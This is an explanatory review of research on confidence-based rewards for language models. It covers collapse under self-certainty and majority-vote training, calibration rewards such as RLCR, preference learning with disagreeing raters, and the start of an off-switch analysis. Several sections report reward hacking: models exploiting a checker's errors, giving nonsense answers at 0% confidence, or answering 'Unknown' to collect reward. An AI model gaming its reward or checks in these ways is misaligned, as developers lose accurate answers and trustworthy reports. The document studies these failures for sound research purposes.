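Sharpening can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers many problems with two possible answers each. It always assigns 60% probability to one answer, and this more likely answer is correct on 70% of the problems. A single sampled answer is right 54% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it is right 70% of the time. A developer could have got the same accuracy without sharpening by taking a majority vote over many samples from the original model. Sharpening also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 60% to 100% on the other 30% of problems.

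### What happens when training continues

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward did as well as or better than training with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

This rise and fall appeared with the first five rewards in the table. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Self-certainty was a partial exception. Training with it stayed stable with any number of samples but improved the model little. Even when the researchers combined everything that had made training more stable, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

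They also trained the model on one problem at a time to see whether it was correcting mistakes. Its answer changed on only three of 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct, which a developer can't check without an answer key.

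The rewards failed in different ways. Sequence probability made responses too short. Token entropy and log-probability per token led to repetition, because both are averages and repeated text is easy to predict. If 200 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 800 repetitive tokens at 0.01 bits each cuts the average to 0.11 bits without adding any reasoning. Performance declined more gradually with majority voting and self-certainty.

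Programming would be a natural use for confidence rewards, because good tests take a lot of work to write. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared training on four confidence rewards with ordinary training on test results. The study left out majority voting because two correct programs can look very different. Its main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 6,753 programming problems.

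With confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With test results as the reward, they stayed at about 5,300. In some other settings, the confidence rewards made responses grow to the limit of about 8,000 tokens, with almost no entropy left.

Accuracy again rose early. With the token-entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that test-based training reached after 100, and then declined. With the self-certainty reward, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Training raised it for both, so their confidence scores overlapped more than after test-based training.

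Jin and colleagues then asked whether confidence training would at least give ordinary training a better starting point. They took models from different points in the self-certainty run and trained each on test results for 40 more steps.

| Starting point | Accuracy after training on test results |
|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% |
| After 50 steps of self-certainty | 15.1% |
| After 80 steps | 12.5% |
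| After 105 steps | 12.0% |

The early start did no harm but brought no lasting benefit, and the later ones left damage that 40 steps didn't repair. A model that had spent 105 steps on the token-entropy reward was less damaged and recovered to 14.8%.

### How much of the early gain comes from confidence?

Some of the early improvement may come from shorter responses rather than from lower uncertainty. Developers cap response length, and a model that reaches the cap before giving its answer gets no credit, so any reward that shortens responses will raise accuracy.

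Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a reward that penalised only length, under a tight limit of about 4,000 tokens. Before training, Qwen3-8B hit the limit on 98.3% of its AIME 2024 responses and got 1.25% right. Training with the length penalty cut the share of responses that hit the limit to 47.1% and raised accuracy to 42.9%. A penalty on total entropy, which also discourages length because every extra token adds to the total, raised accuracy to 34.2%.

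The table shows each method's best model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Correct answers | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| Shorter responses | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Lower total entropy | 52.2% | 60.7% |

A reward that uses neither confidence nor correctness did as well as training on the right answers. This is strong evidence that finishing in time can produce large gains under a tight limit, but it doesn't show how much finishing in time contributed in studies with looser limits. The length penalty and the entropy penalty both later led to collapse.

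Random rewards are another control. When Jin and colleagues repeated their comparison with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of one set of programming problems after training with random rewards, 14.5% with the best of the four confidence rewards, and 18.5% with rewards based on test results. Random rewards were also roughly as good as confidence for a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

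Because accuracy rises and then falls, a developer training without answers also has to know when to stop. The reward can't indicate this, since it keeps improving while accuracy collapses. Zhang and colleagues chose their best models by checking accuracy on AIME problems with known answers.

### Where confidence rewards hold up

Confidence rewards are safer on small sets of problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, using majority votes. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to raise the reward at the expense of accuracy. They suggest that a model can fit a few dozen answers without changing much else. In support of this, the model trained on 512 problems diverged about twice as much from the original as the one trained on 32.

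This makes confidence rewards better suited to test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. It also improved on AIME problems outside the training set. Jin and colleagues had less success with 279 programming problems. Responses took longer to collapse than in the main experiment, but accuracy with self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10%.

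TTRL's results are harder to explain by sharpening alone. If training only made a model repeat its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy couldn't exceed that of a majority vote by the original model. He and colleagues report that on a small set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% right by majority vote over 1,024 samples. After training with TTRL, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. The majority answer to some problems must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem assumes never happens. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can change its answers to others.

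Training can help even when nearly every majority vote is wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model usually agreed on an incorrect answer. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems had improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time, and each run corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on. They had chosen those two knowing that the model's most confident responses to them were usually right, so the test shows that such transfer is possible but not that it is common.

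A wrong vote still gives some correct rewards. If three of eight samples share one wrong answer and the other five give various other wrong answers, the vote mistakenly rewards the three but correctly gives the rest no reward. However, the improvement from wrong votes counts partly against the idea that confidence is a good way to judge answers. The votes couldn't have taught the model the right answers to those 32 problems, so the gain must have come from a more general change, such as becoming more decisive, using the right format or finishing on time.

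The best result for confidence rewards comes from the code study. With Qwen3-4B, training on self-certainty reached 41.5% on one set of programming problems, compared with 34.6% for training on test results. On a newer set the two were about level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. The lead on the first set lasted through all 105 training steps, which is encouraging, but He and colleagues' most stable run lasted much longer, at 1,000 steps.

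It isn't clear whether larger models will avoid collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that models with better mathematical ability generally collapsed later. But in two model families, He and colleagues found that the smaller model stayed stable for longer. None of the models trained in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show what would happen with today's strongest models.

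How long a model takes to collapse may help a developer choose which model to train. He et al. counted how many steps of majority-vote training a model could take before fewer than 1% of its rewards agreed with the true answers. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training. As they define it, the test needs an answer key, because it compares the rewards with known answers, although they list it as needing none.

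### What an outside check adds

An outside check can reveal an error even when all of a model's samples agree. Sampling and voting can bring out knowledge that a single response misses. But if the model has wrongly learned that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book*, the correct name, Sterling Holloway, has to come from an outside source, such as a cast list or someone who has read it.

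In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort rewards by where their evidence comes from: the model itself, a reference such as a known answer, or the consequences of an action, such as whether a program runs. Like Bickford Smith and colleagues, they warn against trusting a model's certainty alone.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Making 33 from 3, 5 and 6 may take several tries, but it is quick to confirm that (5 + 6) × 3 works. A study by He and colleagues used puzzles of this kind to compare a confidence reward with self-verification, in which the model checks each proposed solution and its verdict becomes the reward. Self-verification led to much higher accuracy. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker's mistakes, but they later recovered, and the true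 success rate kept rising.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the label is loose because the same model writes and checks the solutions. The check is still better evidence than the model's confidence because it involves new work on the specific solution, and the model does arithmetic fairly reliably. The method's success depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

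The result from a compiler or a proof checker doesn't depend on the model at all and doesn't become less reliable as the model changes. But a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong, and training will favour such programs.

If a model could give either a warm reply or a blunt one, a confidence reward would favour whichever was already more predictable to the model. People would still have to judge whether the favoured style is one they like, but they wouldn't need to judge every response. In mathematics, a few hundred problems with known answers, kept out of training, would be enough to reveal a ten-point fall in accuracy. A similar number of human comparisons, repeated during training, could show when the model's growing tendency towards one style no longer matched what people want.

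## Can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state its confidence quite accurately on questions like those it trained on, as long as something checks the answers. Its stated confidence also improves on unfamiliar questions, but large errors remain. Unlike the confidence rewards that ended in collapse, this training compares the stated confidence with an outcome, so the model loses reward for being sure and wrong. Using human feedback as that outcome is risky, because a model could learn to predict a rater's approval accurately and still be wrong about the facts.

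### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks, and most reinforcement learning on checkable answers, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of correctly guessing a stranger's birth month, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is why plausible falsehoods persist even in the best models.

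Their later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), found that the great majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

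One remedy, long used in school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points, and declining scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), so with a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when p is above 75%. A developer who wants the model to answer only when p is above a threshold t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

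Kalai and colleagues recommend putting the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust to it. They tested this on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models could decline to answer but were too confident to do so often enough.

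### Scoring a stated probability

A single penalty teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. To teach it the chance itself, developers can have it state a confidence c with each answer and reward it with a proper scoring rule. The two most common are

Brier reward = −(1 − c)² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

log reward = ln c if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

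| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Log, right | Log, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The main difference is in the last column. The Brier reward never falls below −1, while the log reward has no lower limit.

To see why honesty is the best policy under the Brier reward, average it over the two outcomes:

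expected Brier reward = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The stated confidence appears only in the first term, which is highest when c = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21 if it states 70% and −0.30 if it states 100%.

But the model also chooses the answer, which creates a loophole. When it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is 0 if it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The log reward has the same flaw, because its expected value under honest reporting is minus the entropy of the outcome, which is also 0 in both cases. Instead of trying to answer the 70% question, the model can therefore answer "banana", state 0% confidence and collect the maximum reward.

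In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model's calibration became perfect, but its accuracy fell to zero.

### Adding a point for being right

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), closes the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer:

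RLCR reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

An honest model's expected reward is now p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, one with a 20% chance has 0.04, and "banana" still has 0.

The same fix doesn't work for the log reward, because its penalty has no limit and one extra point can't make up for it. Even with the extra point, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.27, so "banana" is still better. An honest attempt is better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

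Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a random process with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. With the log version of the reward, the model was soon giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. With the Brier version, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with almost perfect calibration.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated a confidence.

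The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To compute the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
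|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR, log version | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model stated confidence between 85% and 100% for almost every answer. On unfamiliar questions, answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than half of it elsewhere, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The log version didn't collapse here, so a model won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in its reward.

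The second model did almost as well on calibration error, though using it doubles the number of large models to train and run. RLCR had a clearer advantage in ranking right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar questions, which it did 68% of the time, against 58% for the second model.

Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

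Calibration error can also make a model look better than it is. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated because its usual stated confidence of 85% to 100% happened to match that accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. One way to use the confidence is to sample several answers and weight each one's vote by its confidence, which made the RLCR model more accurate than a plain majority vote did.

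### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In theory, RLCR does not reduce accuracy, because the best answer also has the highest expected reward, but in practice training falls short of this ideal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of problems. Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with RLCR lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B. The largest drop was from 59.5% to 52.1%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

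Lee and Lee were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from RLCR. Their method has the model state a second confidence figure within its reasoning. It penalises any gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and any confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With this method, the Llama model reached 56.7%, with a slightly lower calibration error than under RLCR.

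Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers a question, and they look at the probability it gives to each possible percentage from 0 to 100. The loss is

sum over percentages of (probability of stating it) × (outcome − percentage/100)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss acts on the percentages and not on the choice of answer, so a deliberate mistake brings no benefit. On HotpotQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04. But it cut Qwen2.5-7B's only from 0.63 to 0.42, so the method doesn't work equally well on every model.

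### Which rewards can a model game?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards have the loophole. They call its use confidence reward hacking. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They proved that honest confidence and best effort are both optimal if and only if

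1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c, where f′ and g′ are slopes. If the model's true chance is c, a slight overstatement then gains as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong, on average.
2. That ratio is never positive. More confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c). A right answer then earns at least as much as a wrong one even when the model has no confidence in it.

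The last condition ensures that the model never gains by choosing a worse answer. An honest model's expected reward changes with its chance p of being correct at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest near zero confidence. If this rate isn't negative there, a higher p never lowers the expected reward.

A plain right-or-wrong reward passes all three tests, but only because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the ratio is negative at every c, as it is for RLCR, the model earns a strictly higher expected reward by stating its actual confidence than by stating any other figure.

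Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. The table compares the results for six rewards, with f − g measured near zero confidence.

| Reward | f − g near zero | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 0 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| 1 point for a right answer plus twice the Brier reward | −1 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
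| 1 point for a right answer plus the log reward | −∞ | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier reward alone | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Log reward alone | −∞ | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier reward is doubled, an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The model learned to give up on questions it was likely to get wrong, with responses such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. As a result, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones.

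A user might prefer "Unknown" to an answer with only a 20% chance of being right, but the developer didn't choose the threshold at which the model gives up and may not notice it. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the same reward led the model to give up on everything, including easy problems that a model with ordinary training solved 53% of the time.

It is hard to predict whether a model will exploit the loophole. On another mathematics set and on the original HotpotQA, accuracy with the doubled Brier reward stayed within one percentage point of accuracy with ordinary training. Developers can also make the log reward safe by reducing its weight and limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be. It meets the third condition with a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%.

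Rewards that a model can't game differ in whether they penalize overstated or understated confidence more. RLCR penalizes both equally. If the true chance is 50%, stating either 70% or 30% lowers the average reward by 0.04 points. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards, with f = c and g = c + ln(1 − c), drops by 0.055 points for stating 70% and 0.032 for stating 30%, so it pushes a model that can't estimate its chance exactly towards understating it.

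They ordered eight rewards from those that should leave a model most overconfident to those that should leave it most cautious. Trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters mostly followed this order. A hospital might prefer a reward from the cautious end. But passing the test doesn't always protect accuracy. The model trained with the cautious reward just described scored only 33% on the easy problems in the harder mathematics set, 20 points below ordinary training.

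### One confidence for every level of risk

Behavioural calibration trains a model to answer when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, and to decline otherwise. The user sets t according to how much risk they accept. Someone brainstorming might set it to 0 to see every guess, while someone checking a drug dose might set it to 99%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the direct approach of putting a random threshold t in each training prompt and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. This failed because the model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

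They had more success with a model that states its confidence and leaves the threshold to be applied afterwards. During training, they calculated what the answer would have earned at every threshold and took the average. On their scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. Suppose the model states 80%. Users with thresholds below 80% see the answer, and the rest see a refusal, which earns 0.8 on average over that range. The reward is

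right: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

wrong: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.64

RLCR gives exactly these figures for a stated confidence of 80%, and the two rewards match at every other confidence too. RLCR can therefore be read as training a model for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward a model can't game is a weighted average over thresholds, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

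Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%. The model gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems.

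The researchers also tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. Ranking improved from 56% to 70%, but the model was right only 5.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.46, so it must have stated a confidence of something like 40% to 50% on average. That is much better than the error of 0.82 before training, but anyone relying on the model's stated confidence would still be badly misled.

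### Several answers, each with its own confidence

A confidence of 40% in one answer leaves open where the other 60% belongs. A doctor would want to know whether it is spread over twenty rare diseases or concentrated on appendicitis. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence:

reward = number of right answers − average of (confidence − outcome)² over the list

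Qwen3-8B was trained with a calibration term to list three diagnoses for patients whose symptoms fitted several diseases. The calibration error of its first diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list three diagnoses without that term. Its lists also covered more of the acceptable diagnoses than three separate samples from a single-answer model. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR.

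The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where each question has only one right answer. The model's three answers included the right one about 27% of the time, so their confidences should have added up to about 27% on average, but they tended to add up to 100%, as if one of the answers had to be right. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Training did not correct this, although exploration could in principle have done so.

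### When the outcome is a rater's approval

Damani and colleagues' proof holds for any yes-or-no outcome, so a developer could replace "the answer is correct" with "a rater approved of the answer". The model would then learn to write the answer most likely to be approved and to state that likelihood accurately. In the case of the panicking speaker, if 60% of raters approve of the warm reply, 60% is the right confidence to state, provided users know that it refers to rater approval.

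On factual questions, a rater's approval can differ from the truth. In the earlier summary example, a rater who was right 80% of the time had a 74% chance of approving a summary that was 90% likely to be sound. A policy trained on that rater's approval would state 74% for that summary, 80% for a claim that was certainly true, and 20% for one that was certainly false. Tan and colleagues warn that noise in the grading may affect a model's confidence in this way. This kind of noise does limited harm, because answers that are more likely to be true still get more approval, and a developer who knows the raters' error rate can convert the stated figures back to the probability that an answer is true.

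Mistakes that raters share are much more dangerous. Suppose raters judge from memory who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book*, and 70% approve the answer "Scarlett Johansson" while 40% approve the correct answer, "Sterling Holloway". Under the RLCR reward, answering "Johansson" has an expected reward of 0.49, and answering "Holloway" has 0.16. The policy therefore learns to answer "Johansson" with 70% confidence. This confidence matches the approval rate exactly, but the answer is always wrong, and converting the stated confidence to another figure would not recover the correct one.

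Comparisons add a further complication because a response's chance of winning depends on the other response. If raters always compare two responses from the current policy, the average win rate is 50% however good the policy becomes, so a calibrated policy would always report 50% confidence on average. Asking raters whether a single response is acceptable avoids this problem.

None of these training studies used human ratings as the outcome. Most relied on answers a program could match, and Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker can make training unstable. *ConfTuner* comes closest to a direct test. It compares its method with LACIE, an earlier method that trains a model on how convincing another model finds its answers. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.28 before training, 0.24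 with LACIE and 0.11 with the Brier loss on correctness. The order was the same for the other two models. This fits the worry that a judge's impression is a poor substitute for the truth, but the two methods also use different losses, and LACIE's judge was a model, not a person.

A developer could avoid the problem by using human ratings to train the response and checked facts to train the stated confidence. One of Damani and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the two can be trained separately. They took a model that had already learned to answer questions and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and stated confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.0%, while calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08. Nobody in these studies tried this on a model trained with human preferences, but doing so would require only a set of factual questions with known answers alongside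 the usual ratings.

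## When is it better to keep uncertainty than to remove it?

It is better for a model to stay uncertain when it could become more certain only by ignoring some raters, trusting a doubtful score, overruling a person who knows better or changing what people want. Researchers have tested the first two problems in small experiments on reward models. The argument for leaving decisions to people rests on theorems about idealised agents, and much of the evidence about changing what people want comes from simulations.

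### Raters who disagree for good reason

If 60% of raters prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker, an ideal reward model scores it 0.41 points above the blunt one. RLHF turns this slight preference into near certainty. Suppose the starting model gave the two replies equal probability. The best policy under the RLHF objective then gives the warm reply odds of e^(0.41/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β = 0.1, the policy gives the warm reply 98% of the time. The reward model is accurate, but 40% of raters now almost always get the reply they like less.

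Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. One of their examples is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students on low incomes. If mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to each of the richer 80% and 10 points to each of the other 20%, it is worth 1.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out. More comparisons would only make the reward model more certain of that ranking.

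Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another response. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B therefore comes first, even though most raters prefer A. If the majority lied and ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win, so raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the responses' average value from comparisons, which show what each person prefers but not how strongly.

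Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's, raters choose A 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. The spread represents differences between raters or between the standards they apply, so it doesn't vanish as the data grows.

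The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and they hid which instruction applied. The responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores on this combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. For a second version of the method, which allows ranges of any shape, the figures were 41%, 63% and 53%, respectively. Both versions detected the conflict, but their results on the same data differ too much for either percentage to be a direct measure of how much raters disagree.

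The researchers next scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, so a response scored high only if it did well by both standards. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
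| The same, scored by the bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range of any shape | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious version made roughly half as many mistakes on jailbreaks as the ordinary model, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. Without the cautious scoring, the new methods did worse than the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a policy on them.

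Cautious scoring works less well when the conflict is between people. In the Pell Grant example, if leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is −1, so the cautious choice is to leave it out. If mentioning it counts as 0 instead, the worst result of leaving it out is −10, so the cautious choice is to mention it. Everyone's preferences are the same in both versions, and comparisons can't show which zero point is right, so developers have to decide whose losses matter most.

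The chatbot can often reduce this uncertainty for an individual user, though. It could ask about a student's family income and mention the grant only if the student might qualify. Removing the uncertainty in training, by adopting the majority's preference, would be a mistake when the chatbot could resolve it correctly by asking one question.

### Avoiding responses with doubtful scores

A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few labels. This matters because a policy trained on its scores will learn to produce the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are all worth 5 points, and the reward model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average, and all of the extra 2.5 points are error.

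A common remedy is to train the policy on a lower confidence bound:

cautious score = mean score − k × standard deviation of the score

A larger k makes the policy more cautious. With k = 1, a response with a mean score of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 gets 4 points, while one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 5.5. The policy therefore learns to give the second response, even though the first has the higher mean.

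*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) describes variance-aware RLHF. Gopalan and a student trained ten reward models independently on the same preference data and found that their scores often differed considerably, even for a harmless question about Superman. Ordinary RLHF limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. The variance-aware version sets tighter limits on movement towards responses whose scores are uncertain, which Gopalan says is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the reward.

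Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function that fits the feedback, without assigning probabilities to them, and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best option. Suppose the feedback leaves two reward functions possible. Response A is worth 10 points under one and 2 under the other, while B is worth 6 and 5. Choosing A loses at most 3 points and choosing B loses at most 4, so the method picks A. Maximising the worst-case score is also a reasonable form of caution, but it would lead to B, because B's lowest score is 5 and A's is 2.

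If the policy must always give the same response, the smallest worst-case loss here is 3 points. Lazzati and Metelli call this figure the uninformativeness of the feedback. When it is near zero, the uncertainty is harmless, because one option is nearly the best under every remaining reward function. Their guarantees cover a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they illustrated the method with a small experiment that did not involve a language model.

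Uncertainty penalties don't protect against errors that all the reward models share. If all the models overrate a response equally, their disagreement is zero and no value of k helps. A larger k would compensate if disagreement understated the error by the same factor for every response. Training on the cautious score pushes the policy from errors the models disagree on towards errors they share. Gleave and Irving's ensembles had shared errors because every copy started from the same pretrained model. Gopalan's reward models were trained independently but on the same data, so they could still share any mistake in that data.

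A response can also be predictable without being good. In Wang's experiment, penalising disagreement drove a simulated robot towards predictable places and more collisions.

Caution also conflicts with active learning, which sends raters the responses whose scores are most uncertain. If raters see only what a cautious policy writes, they will rarely see those responses, and the reward model won't learn that some of them are good. Developers could avoid this by collecting comparisons from a less cautious copy of the policy and applying the penalty only to the version that users talk to.

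### Letting a person decide

A model can propose a doubtful action and let someone else decide, instead of avoiding it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

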